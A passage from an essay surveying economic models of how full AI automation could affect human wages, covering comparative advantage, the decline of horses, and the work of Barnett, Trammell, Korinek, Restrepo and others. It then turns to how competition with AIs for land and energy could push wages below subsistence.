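| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes 30 extra buns in 8 hours and trades them for 15 hot dogs that it would have needed 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hot dogs and saves the 20 hours it would have spent on buns. Both countries save time, even though Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

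The example shows that trade helps Sylvania, but not that Sylvanians can live on what they earn. Suppose a Sylvanian family needs at least 30 hot dogs and 30 buns a week to survive and can work only 40 hours. Getting that food takes 50 hours of work without trade and 45 with it, so the family starves in both cases.

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, not what the job pays. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* notes that today, despite many opportunities to trade, about 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished and a billion can't afford a healthy diet. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who built an online tool to demonstrate comparative advantage for humans and AIs, acknowledged that the principle isn't enough to ensure that people flourish.

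The example also assumes that Sylvania can always go back to feeding itself in 50 hours, which requires fields and ovens. If Freedonians outbid Sylvanians for the fields, Sylvanians can no longer feed themselves, and it is much less reassuring that trade leaves them better off than self-sufficiency would. Yudkowsky adds that Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more by taking people's land than by trading with them. In the market case, property law forbids taking the land but doesn't stop anyone from buying or renting it.

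Another weakness is that Freedonia has a fixed number of workers. Suppose an AI lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could file some papers in ten minutes, while a human clerk would take an hour. If there is only one such AI, ten minutes of its time are worth $167, so it gains by paying the clerk $20 to file them. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, having a copy file the papers costs 17 cents, and nobody will pay the clerk more than that.

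Defenders of the principle reply that ordinary workers have faced similar competition before. Over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport brought them into competition with many millions of more skilled people, and their incomes rose. But those skilled people could work only so many hours a day, and training more of them was slow. This history is much less encouraging about competition with AI experts that a company can copy.

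### What happened to horses

Horses are the best-known case of workers whose labour became worth less than their food. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) recounts that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways and the telegraph had replaced some of their work, but the growing economy created more. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years in which new machines had not reduced the overall demand for horses.

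Engines then replaced horses and mules within about two generations. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) put the number on farms at almost 26 million in 1920 and less than 3.4 million in 1958. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Bostrom's figure of 2 million horses by the early 1950s looks too low beside Csorba's count of more than 6 million horses and mules in 1952.

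A third of American farms still used horses or mules for field work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days that year. A 1943 study had found that a tractor could do some jobs for as little as half the operating cost of mules.

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, explains that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed. Each horse still had a comparative advantage in some task, but farmers would have lost money by keeping it to do that task.

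However, the fall in horse numbers is a poor guide to how people would die. Owners decided how many foals to breed, so much of the decline probably came from owners not replacing their horses. Csorba reports that slaughter for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, accounted for only 6 percent of the decline on farms in 1940 and about 40 percent between 1948 and 1958. People who depend on their labour, by contrast, would already be alive and need food when that labour lost its value.

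Horses were useful for little except muscle power, while people who lost physical jobs could move to work that needed judgement or conversation. That helps explain why the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to horses in 1966, has so far been wrong about people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that his warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10 percent after rising from one business cycle to the next, but the long rise ended there. Under full automation, displaced workers could no longer escape by changing jobs, since machines could do the new jobs too.

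Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can own property, vote and revolt. These are ways to get an income when wages fail, but they don't give us reason to expect wages to hold up. The only difference they list that bears on wages after full automation is that customers may want other people to serve them.

### Multiplying the workforce

The economic argument that wages will fall doesn't need the horses. Matthew Barnett set out a simple version in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by a research group that studies trends in AI. His formula for output is the same as Hanson's, except that it has no separate term for computers:

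Y = A·L^a·K^b

As before, L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to no more than 1. The wage, or marginal product of labour, is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology also grows.

AIs that can replace workers again count as labour. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, a tenfold increase in labour without new factories cuts the wage by 60 percent. Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after such AIs arrive, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would be a huge project.

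AIs could also build factories, so he next considers labour and capital growing together. If a and b add up to exactly 1, the wage stays the same. To support this case, he imagines an exact copy of Earth, with all its workers, machines and land. The two Earths together would produce twice as much as one.

But investment can't make more land. If land has its own exponent, c, and the three exponents add up to 1, then a and b add up to less than 1. With exponents of 0.6 and 0.3, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital cuts the wage by 21 percent.

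That is a fairly gentle decline. A worker on $55,000 a year earns about 50 times the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day. For that wage to fall to the line, labour and capital would have to grow together by a factor of 10¹⁷. If AIs multiplied without any new factories, labour would have to grow about 18,000-fold, or only about 180-fold if a were 0.25, as in Hanson's model. Factories that lag behind AIs could therefore cause a wage collapse within a few decades much more easily than a shortage of land could.

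These figures measure the wage in goods in general, which makes it look safer than it is. In the same formula, the wage measured in land falls tenfold whenever labour grows tenfold, whatever the exponents. A worker who could rent 50 times the land needed for food could rent just enough after a 50-fold increase in labour. Wages could therefore buy plenty of electronics but too little food to live on, depending on how AIs and people compete for land and energy.

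Better technology would push wages up. A rise of 26 percent in A would cancel the 21 percent fall, and a larger population of AI researchers might achieve that quickly. Barnett thinks this could keep wages high, or even raise them, for many years, but he doesn't expect it to last, because technology must eventually approach physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

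Barnett expects the Malthusian pattern to return once progress slows, with wages falling towards the cost of maintaining a worker. Like Hanson, he thinks that cost could be lower for machines than for people.

Barnett estimates a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Both are guesses informed by the model rather than results from it. He allows for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and a period in which managers don't trust AIs with important decisions. He is still broadly optimistic about human welfare because he expects people to have income from investments, governments or charity.

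One objection to the model is that AI might belong in K rather than L. Computers are machines that people buy, and more capital raises wages in this formula. With the same exponents, a tenfold increase in K alone doubles the wage. Two centuries of mechanisation fit this pattern. Power looms and goods trains replaced many workers, but they still needed some people to run them, and wages rose. The predicted outcome for people shouldn't depend on whether we count AI as K or L, so we need a model that shows when machines help workers and when they only replace them.

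### When wages rise instead

The economist Philip Trammell treats AI as capital from the start. Almost any model of full automation implies that output would rise greatly and that workers would get a much smaller share of it. Wages could therefore rise or fall, depending on whether output grows by a larger factor than the workers' share shrinks.

In Trammell's account, the effect on wages depends on returns to scale and on how closely machines substitute for people. If machines are perfect substitutes, a person adds nothing that more machines wouldn't. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, machines can produce output without people, but adding machines still makes a person's work more valuable. The table gives the effect on wages as capital grows without limit, assuming technology doesn't make people more productive.

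| Returns to scale | Close but imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

For constant returns, take the formula Y = (√K + √L)², where K is capital and L is labour, fixed at one unit. Machines alone can produce any amount, since output is K even if nobody works. With 100 units of capital, output is 121 and the wage is 11. With 10,000 units, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101. The worker's share of output falls from about 9 percent to 1 percent, but the wage rises about ninefold.

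An economy with output Y = √(K + L) has decreasing returns, and a unit of capital in it does the same work as a unit of labour. With 99 units of capital and one of labour, output is 10 and the wage is 0.05. Raising capital to 9,999 units raises output to 100 but cuts the wage to 0.005, because human workers and many more robots now share whatever resource is fixed.

Many people would expect the second result in every case, because they see no reason to hire a person if a robot can do the job for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that if a kilowatt-hour can do that much valuable work, people will pay a lot for it. The owner of the power station gets rich, and the worker need not be any poorer. The intuition does hold for a single trade, such as bricklaying, where pay falls if many robots start doing the work and nothing else changes. To extend it to the whole economy,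 we have to assume that something else is scarce.

The outcome for perfect substitutes under constant returns, listed as uncertain, depends partly on how much capital it takes to build a robot. Robots, like people, need equipment such as vehicles and buildings, so adding robots is much like adding people. In Trammell's version of this case, if equipment has an exponent of one-third in the production function, the wage settles in proportion to the cube root of the capital that goes into one robot. Robots that take eight times as much capital to build leave the human wage twice as high, even though both kinds of robot can do every job.

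Some workers could also earn more and more because machines complement their work, while everyone else's wages stood still or fell, and the average wage would not show this split.

### Capital that leaves workers behind

Wages can fall even with constant returns if capital moves away from uses that help workers. Suppose robots can produce goods alone, with each unit of capital producing R units of output, or people can produce them with tools, making √(K₂·L) units, where K₂ is the capital invested in tools and L is labor. Investors put capital wherever an extra unit earns more, so they move it out of tools until an extra unit earns R in both uses.

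With one unit of labour, this leaves 1/(4R²) units of capital in tools and a wage of 1/(4R). If robots become ten times as productive, people end up with a hundredth of the tools and a tenth of the wage. A warehouse company that can earn 50 percent a year on robots won't buy forklifts for human drivers that earn 5 percent. Wages fall even though no land has run out and the economy as a whole has become far richer.

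Better tools could offset this. In the example, if technology makes each worker B times as productive, the wage becomes B/(4R). The wage then holds steady only if technology that helps people improves as fast as technology that replaces them. Companies trying to automate everything have little reason to make both improve at the same rate. This seems a more immediate threat to wages than a shortage of land, because it could begin as soon as robots offered much better returns than ordinary equipment.

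Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, because owners of natural resources receive only a small part of total income. That is a fair reason to doubt that scarce land would make wages crash in the early years of full automation. It is much weaker evidence about an economy thousands of times larger, where those owners might receive most of the income. Barnett and Trammell largely agree about which conditions would lower wages, but Barnett is more confident that those conditions will hold.

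### How far wages might fall

Korinek and Suh divide work into many small tasks and suppose that machines take them over in order of difficulty. As long as only people can do some of the tasks, adding machines makes people's work more valuable, because every product needs those tasks too. But as automation spreads, the same number of workers crowds into fewer tasks. Past a certain point, there are too many workers for the tasks that are left, so some go back to tasks that machines can also do, and wages drop to what a machine earns.

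Workers lose their advantage when the automated share of tasks reaches K/L ÷ (1 + K/L), where K/L is the amount of capital per unit of labour. Korinek and Suh's simulations begin with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour and 61 percent of tasks automated. If the capital stock didn't grow, workers would lose their advantage once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. Saving enlarges the capital stock and so raises this threshold, which means wages depend on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation.

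If full automation takes 20 years, wages in the simulation rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, after which the economy grows by 18 percent a year. If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Wages do worse if production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals or land. When a tenth of income goes to that fixed factor, wages peak after about ten years, even if automation only continues at its traditional pace.

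In the model, wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so good wage figures for 2025 or 2026 would be weak evidence that wages will survive full automation. Workers have received roughly half or more of all income for two centuries, though economists dispute whether the share has slipped since the 1980s. That record is also weak evidence, because throughout that time there were important tasks that no machine could do.

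By Korinek and Suh's formulas, the wage falls from 1.40 units of output to 0.5, a drop of 64 percent, which may be less severe than the word "collapse" suggests. If wages fell by the same proportion everywhere, people already close to hunger would go hungry first. An American earning $55,000 would be left with about $20,000, which would be disastrous for a family with a mortgage but still far above subsistence. Someone in a poor country who earns $2,500 a year would be left with about $890, below the World Bank's poverty line.

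Trammell doubts that such a calculation can predict where wages would end up. Korinek and Suh describe production with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, one for how easily capital replaces labour and one for capital's weight in production. They fit both to today's economy, then raise the first until replacement is perfect while holding the second fixed. Trammell found no particular reason to hold the second number fixed rather than some combination of the two, and says that Korinek agreed when they discussed it.

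The predicted wage depends heavily on this choice. Suppose ease of replacement starts at 0.5 and capital's weight at 0.3. If the weight stays fixed while ease of replacement rises to 1, the wage ends at 0.7. If the gap between the two numbers stays fixed instead, the weight rises to 0.8 and the wage ends at 0.2. We can't determine from today's data which assumption to use. The general mechanism survives this criticism, but neither the 64 percent fall nor the result that wages in rich countries would stay well above subsistence is a reliable forecast.

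Korinek and Suh find that if machines also automate research and speed up technological progress, wages can start growing after the collapse, because the technology raises what both people and machines produce. They expect fixed factors to slow this growth eventually, but did not model the two effects together.

### The price of replacing a person

A more recent model, from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), links wages to the price of computing. It assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He suggests that bottleneck work might include producing food and energy, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics.

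AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. A worker then earns the value of the computing power their work saves. Suppose replacing a nurse for a year would take computing power that could otherwise produce $60,000 of goods. Hospitals will then pay a nurse up to $60,000. If the world's computing power grows a thousandfold, the nurse still earns $60,000, but nurses' share of total income falls to almost nothing.

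Better software can lower that wage, and people lose most when it reduces the computing power needed for their own job before it does so for other jobs. If a new program did a nurse's work with a tenth of the computing power, a nurse who couldn't change jobs would earn a little more than a tenth as much. But if every kind of work needed only a tenth of the computing power, each unit the nurse saved would produce ten times as much elsewhere, and the nurse's wage wouldn't change.

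Restrepo's model also shows what happens to comparative advantage when one trading partner is enormous. If Freedonia is far larger than Sylvania, it keeps making both hot dogs and buns, and prices settle at its own production costs. Sylvania then gets 2.25 buns for each hot dog instead of 2, and its families need to work 43 hours and 20 minutes for a week's food instead of 45 hours. These are the best terms Sylvania can get, but a family that can work only 40 hours still can't earn enough food. An hour of Sylvanian work is worth 36 minutes of Freedonian work, which may be very little if Freedonia's workers are machines.

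Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. He imagines a zone without AI. If one worker in a hundred moved there and produced in the old way, they would earn the old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding to it, which equals their new wages. In a competitive economy, resources are already where they produce most, so the move can't raise total output. The new wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

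This argument is strong if people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if production also needs some other limited resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. People who farmed in the old way would need land, and AI companies might pay more for that land than the whole harvest was worth. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy enough to limit the damage.

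Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion* that the gains to workers are much less certain. They doubt that returns would be constant, since materials such as rare earths could still limit production. They also note that Restrepo compares an economy with no automation to one with complete automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, so complete automation could leave them worse off than they are now, even if they were still better off than workers with no automation. Past automation has tended to lower wages when it took over the most expert parts of a job.

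Individual workers could be hurt in any case. Companies automate gradually if computing power is scarce, which gives people time to move to other tasks. But if computing power is plentiful and software limits automation, a breakthrough can end a well-paid job at once. In Restrepo's model, a worker whose last remaining task becomes automatable always takes a pay cut, because the old wage included a premium for doing something no machine could do.

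Fortune (2026) reported a more optimistic side of this work: much of what people do may never be important enough to automate. That is a possible result of the model, but it doesn't mean these jobs would pay well. Companies leave them to people because people do them for less than the computing power would cost. If replacing a potter would take $5,000 worth of computing power a year, the potter earns less than that.

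### Work that customers want people to do

Human workers would have more protection if customers specifically wanted a person to do the work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention actors, athletes, bartenders, coaches, teachers and therapists. Thompson and colleagues think computing power could hardly replace athletes, because human struggle and achievement are much of what spectators pay for. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not replace sprinters, just as motorcycles have not.

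Even a weak preference for human service could support a lot of wages in a rich economy. If world output grew a hundredfold and buyers spent 1 percent of it on human service, that spending would equal today's entire output, which is more than all workers now earn. This requires people to keep spending a steady share of their income on human service as they get richer. If they only want a fixed amount, such as one haircut a month from a human barber, their growing wealth won't create more jobs.

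Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive much better machines. A patient might choose a human therapist over today's software, but perhaps not over an AI that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society reserves for humans even though machines could do them. They think these jobs could disappear if AI judges became so much fairer that it was hard to justify sending anyone before a human one, or if robots became so lifelike that worshippers couldn't tell which priests were human.

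A government could also reserve work for people by law. In Korinek and Suh's model, slowing automation can keep wages growing indefinitely. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces almost none of what it could have. A country that slowed automation would also have to stop its companies from moving to countries that didn't.

The money also might not reach everyone. A billion people can watch a football match that employs only 22 players at a time. People still keep horses for riding and racing, but *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* puts the fall in horse numbers since 1890 at 40 percent worldwide and 90 percent in Europe. Face-to-face work such as teaching and nursing spreads the money more widely, because each worker can serve only a few people. But these workers need customers who can pay, and after full automation most of the customers' money would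 come from property or the state.

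## Competition between humans and AIs for land and energy

As Barnett's formula implies, a wage can still buy most of the other goods it used to while buying much less land and energy, which people need for food and shelter. How much less it could buy depends on how many machine workers there will be and what limits their number.

### How scarcity returns while output grows

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz separate inputs that an economy can reproduce, such as factories and machine workers, from inputs it can't, such as land.

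In the short run, machine workers are added before new factories are built for them. Suppose output is √(K·L), with 100 units of capital (K) and 100 human workers (L). Output is then 100, split equally between workers and the owners of capital. Adding one machine worker raises output by about 0.5, which goes to the machine's owner. It also lowers the wage slightly, so the 100 people together lose about 0.25, and the owners of capital gain the same amount without supplying any more capital.

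In the longer run, the economy builds more factories too. If it can reproduce every input cheaply enough, it can grow exponentially without new inventions, and wages may return to their original level. In that case, workers would be no poorer than before, even as their share of a huge economy shrank toward zero.

This changes if production also needs a fixed factor such as land. The price of that factor then rises until further growth is no longer profitable, real wages fall, and the gains go to landowners. Korinek and Stiglitz add that workers could lose out even if production needed no land, because they need somewhere to live, and a wage that buys as many chairs as before is worth less if housing costs three times as much.

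People might not notice the problem at first. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, AIs begin by bidding up the prices of things that most people have little use for, such as silicon, while everyone enjoys cheaper goods. Fierce competition for land and energy comes later. Even then, Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population might shrink without anyone starving, because people who can't afford to raise children may have fewer of them. That is plausible if land and energy prices rise over several generations, but if they rise within ten or twenty years, having fewer children does little for adults who are already alive.

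Technology could also ease competition for land. As a larger share of income goes to land, inventors have more reason to find ways to use less of it. At the best yields, perhaps a tenth of today's cropland could feed everyone, but further savings would probably require making food without crops.

### What a wage buys once machines stop multiplying

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, turned this reasoning into a model in which humans and machines both supply work, use resources to maintain themselves, and multiply if they get more than they need. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as he told the Darden School of Business. In the simplest version, output is

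Y = T^α · (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α).

T is the fixed factor, such as land or energy. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each human and each machine does. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the share of income that goes to the owners of T. Each human needs s_h units of output to stay alive, and each machine needs s_m for power and repairs.

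The result takes only a few steps to derive. Human and machine work are interchangeable here, so the market pays the same amount, w, for each unit of work, whoever does it. A human earns w·A_h and a machine earns w·A_m. As long as a machine earns more than its upkeep, it pays to build another. Every new machine adds to the total amount of work, which lowers w because T is fixed. Building stops when w·A_m = s_m, and at that point w = s_m/A_m. The human wage is therefore

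s_m · A_h / A_m.

Dividing this by what a human needs gives

wage ÷ need = (A_h/s_h) ÷ (A_m/s_m).

If machines do ten times as much work as people per unit of upkeep, a human wage buys a tenth of what a person needs to subsist. This is true whether the machines work faster or need less upkeep.

Suppose 40 people work 1,000 fields, α is one half, and one unit of output keeps a person alive. Someone then invents a machine that does as much work as a person but needs only a tenth of a unit to run.

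| | People only | After machines multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0 | 24,960 |
| Total output | 200 | 5,000 |
| Wage | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Rent per field | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Total rent | 100 | 2,500 |

Output grows 25-fold, while the wage falls from two and a half times subsistence to a tenth of it. A day's wage used to rent 25 fields for a day and now rents a twenty-fifth of one. In practice, few people would work for such a wage, because nobody can live on it. Korinek and Stiglitz note that an employer can't expect workers to be productive if it pays them less than they need to eat, so without other support these people would be unemployed.

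But the total rent would feed all 40 people more than 60 times over. Restrepo makes the same point about his model of AI and wages, in which the total of wages and land rents rises even if AI does not expand the supply of land. Whether people eat depends on who receives the rent, and a government could tax it without reducing the amount of land.

Wages could fall quickly once machines had multiplied to their limit. Korinek and Stiglitz, like Hanson, expect computing power per dollar to double about every two years, while the human body's needs hardly change. If machines' work per unit of upkeep doubled at that rate, a wage that just covered subsistence would fall to a tenth of it in less than seven years. But the economy is still far from that limit, and people's productivity, A_h, might rise too. If better tools raised it tenfold, the wage in the example would return to subsistence.

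### Three exceptions

Korinek extended the argument to many goods and any kind of production, and assumed that machines keep improving at their own tasks. Human wages and population then fall towards zero unless AIs have no property rights, humans can meet their basic needs without scarce resources that AIs compete for, or AIs depend on human labour.

If AIs own nothing, machines still earn their upkeep, but people receive all the rent. Machines then support a larger human population. If people shared all the output, the 1,000 fields in the example could keep 1,000 people alive without machines and nearly 2,800 with them. Korinek notes that we can describe this arrangement either as humans owning the machines or as machines being free but having no wealth.

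This protects humanity as a whole, but not every person. If one of the 40 people owned all the fields, the other 39 would still earn only a tenth of what they need to subsist, even though no AI owned anything. Human-owned companies can also bid for land on behalf of their machines. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble independent AIs in some ways, since they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while shareholders have little control.

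Existing ownership gives people much more control over some inputs than others. People, companies and governments own nearly all farmland, so an AI would have to buy or rent it from them. Morocco and Western Sahara have about two-thirds of the world's known phosphate reserves, so most countries depend on trade for phosphorus. Governments often grant water rights through permits, which they could reserve for farms and households. Nobody owns the sunlight in space, so an AI-run company could collect it without paying anyone on Earth.

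People who own land or energy might also sell it to AIs. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AIs to be more patient than people and to earn more from the same resources, so AIs could offer prices that many people would accept. They suggest that it may be necessary to limit sales to AIs and give people permanent rights to a flow of energy, which would create a kind of human "reservation" in an economy that AIs dominate. This would protect people only as long as AIs respected those rights.

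The exception for inputs that AIs don't want looks weak, mainly because AIs could use the sunlight that grows human food. Growing one person's food takes about 10 to 20 kilowatts of sunlight on good land. Solar panels covering the same land would produce 2 to 4 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run a few one-kilowatt machines. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity is worth $880 to $1,750 a year before paying for the panels. This is comparable to the entire annual income of someone at the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3 a day, which is $1,095.

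As long as there is enough cheap desert for solar panels, farmers can keep a field in crops without paying the full value of the electricity that panels could generate there. Panels would have to produce many times today's world energy supply before good farmland became one of the last places left to put them. Land near cities and power lines could become expensive much sooner.

Water is less of a problem if energy is cheap. Machines can use seawater or air for cooling, and desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3 kilowatt-hours. Desalinating the 2,000 to 5,000 litres used to produce one person's daily food would therefore take 250 to 625 watts of continuous power. Most crops grow on rain and don't need desalinated water, but in dry regions, competition for energy would also raise the price of water.

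Phosphorus is the best candidate for a resource that AIs would leave to people. Their main use for it might be in lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain roughly 0.4 kilograms of phosphorus per kilowatt-hour of storage. Making 5 billion kilowatt-hours of these batteries a year would take as much phosphorus as everyone's food contains. AIs could recycle the batteries or use another type, but crops need phosphorus. Even so, Korinek's exception requires AIs to want none of the scarce inputs to human necessities, and cheap phosphorus wouldn't help people who can't afford land to farm.

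The exception for essential human labour holds today. AI companies can't let their workforce starve because they need people to build power lines, run chip factories and mine metals. Full automation would end this dependence if machines could also produce everything they need. The four inputs would not then require human labour, since sunlight needs no workers and machines could run farms, desalination plants and phosphate mines.

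AIs wouldn't need people as customers. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek concluded that an economy of machines producing only for other machines is possible. The robots' owners could stop growing food and make parts and electricity for more robots instead, so the warehouses full of unsold food that Moravec described are unlikely.

### Whether the solar system removes the limit

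Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that AIs might overcome one resource limit after another, just as people have so far avoided running out of fossil fuels. They estimate that humans use about 0.1 percent of the energy Earth receives from the Sun. The correct figure is nearer 0.01 percent, so energy use could double about three more times than they implied before it equaled the energy Earth receives. The table starts from 20 terawatts, roughly today's world energy supply.

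| Energy supply | Doublings needed | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 18 months each | Years at 3 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 13 | 20 | about 300 |
| The Sun's full output | 44 | 44 | 66 | about 1,000 |

The Sun's output is 19 trillion times today's energy supply, but a supply that doubled every 18 months would reach that limit within a human lifetime. Waste heat would force most of this growth off Earth well before the thirteenth doubling.

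Expanding to other stars wouldn't let AIs keep doubling their energy use every year, because the space they can reach expands no faster than light. The year after their 44th yearly doubling, they would need a second Sun's worth of energy, but the nearest star system is more than four light-years away. Roughly ten thousand stars lie within 100 light-years. Even if each were as bright as the Sun, they would allow fewer than 14 more doublings, and reaching all of them would take at least a century.

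In Korinek's simple model, more resources delay the fall in wages but don't change where wages end up, because the final wage doesn't depend on the quantity of resources. If the 40 people had a million fields instead of a thousand, there would eventually be about 25 million machines, and the wage would still be a tenth of subsistence. Wages fall unless the supply of land and energy grows at least as fast as the amount of machine work.

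A delay of 44 years would still matter a great deal to people alive today, and one of 1,000 years would matter even more. Space could also help by limiting the price of land on Earth. A collector near Earth's orbit that always faces the Sun receives nearly eight times as much sunlight as the same area of ground on average. If machines could build such collectors cheaply, no AI would pay more for a field than the same energy would cost in space. Food would then stay affordable for anyone with a modest income, at least until sites in space became scarce too.

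### Whether AIs would keep multiplying

The scenario in which humans are left without subsistence depends on machines multiplying whenever they earn more than their upkeep. Humans stopped doing this as they grew richer and chose to have fewer children. AIs might likewise prefer to improve themselves rather than make copies, or might not want copies. And as long as people own the machines, the owners decide how many to build.

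But a machine's earnings belong to its owner, which gives investors a reason to build machines that parents don't have for raising children. Investors would stop building slightly earlier than Korinek's model assumes, because they also want a return on what they spent. Suppose each machine in the example takes one unit of output to build and investors want a return of 5 percent a year. They stop when a machine earns 0.15 rather than 0.1, and the human wage settles at 0.15, still far below subsistence.

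Restraint by most AIs might not be enough either. If one AI in a thousand made one copy of itself every year, and each copy did the same, the copies would outnumber all the other AIs after about ten years. Hanson makes a similar argument about uploaded workers.

Some rule would therefore have to bind even the AIs and owners who most want growth. A government could limit the number of machines or the land they may use, and landowners could refuse to sell. A limit in one country would do little to hold down the world price of food or fuel if machines kept multiplying elsewhere. Unlimited multiplication isn't inevitable, but preventing it would probably require countries to cooperate and AIs to be moderate.

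### Whether cheap goods make land expensive

It may seem that land must become expensive when machines make everything else cheap, because people will have more money left to spend on it. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, proves that this happens only under certain conditions. Song's model has an automated good, a fixed good such as land, and a basic resource that people can use directly or turn into the automated good. The total rent on the fixed good is

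p·S = (β/γ) · (M − q·X).

Here p is the price of the fixed good, S is its quantity, M is the total amount of the basic resource, and q·X is the amount that goes into the automated good. The parameters β and γ measure how much people want the fixed good and the basic resource. Rent therefore rises only if total spending on the automated good falls.

Suppose M is 1,000 and β equals γ. If people spend 600 on automated goods, land rent is 400. When these goods become ten times cheaper to produce, people might buy only five times as much. Spending on them then falls to 300, and rent rises to 700. If people buy more than ten times as much, spending on the goods increases and rent falls.

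Whether cheaper production of a good raises or lowers rent depends on how quickly people value extra units less. Song measures this by the curvature of demand, ρ = −x·v″(x)/v′(x), where v(x) is the value a person gets from x units. If people are alike, cheaper production raises rent when ρ is above 1, leaves it unchanged when ρ equals 1, and lowers it when ρ is below 1. For food, ρ is probably above 1, because people don't eat ten times as much when food becomes ten times cheaper.

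Even computing power doesn't have to earn rent forever. In one of Song's simulations, better technology makes a fixed stock of computers so productive that their rent almost disappears. In another, where output remains strictly limited, the rent rises from about 446 to 607.

Song's result is a good reason not to predict expensive land from cheap goods alone. But it doesn't refute Korinek's argument, because the machines in Song's model use no land. They only change what people spend on it, and the rent can never exceed β·M/γ. Korinek's machines need the scarce input themselves, and their demand for it grows with their numbers. Song's model also has no minimum level of consumption for survival, so it can describe unequal access to land but not starvation.

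### What AI demand has done to prices so far

Demand from AI has already priced some people out of goods they used to buy. The clearest example is smartphones, which need memory chips. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), the market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. AI orders and long-term contracts take up about half of memory makers' available capacity. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, but IDC expects only about 180 million in 2027.

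Part of the rise in the average price comes from cheap models disappearing rather than from the same phones costing more, but this still hurts people who can afford only cheap phones. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to fall by 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa in 2027, compared with 3 percent in the United States. Counterpoint, another research firm, predicts a worldwide fall of 6 percent, about half of what IDC expects.

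This resembles the bidding that Moravec described, except that companies can build more memory factories. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, although it thinks AI and servers will get the first of the new supply. The shortage shows what happens when demand grows faster than factories can, rather than when an input is permanently fixed.

Electricity is closer to subsistence, and the effects on its price are smaller. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that data centres had raised US wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 percent by 2025, and by 15 percent in northern Virginia. It expects the national increase to reach 12.3 percent by 2028. About half of the increase in payments to power stations goes to plants that would have run anyway. Those plants earn more because power is scarce, so their extra income is a rent, at least for now.

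The largest effects are in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its customers pay power stations to be available when demand peaks. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion of these charges to data centres, 46 percent of the total over four auctions. In the first half of 2026, this raised the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour by about $11, to $114.50.

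Such increases can be temporary. Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US* reports that the price of keeping plants available on the neighbouring Midwestern grid reached a record for the summer of 2025. When suppliers offered 3.4 percent more capacity in the next auction, the annual average price fell by more than 40 percent.

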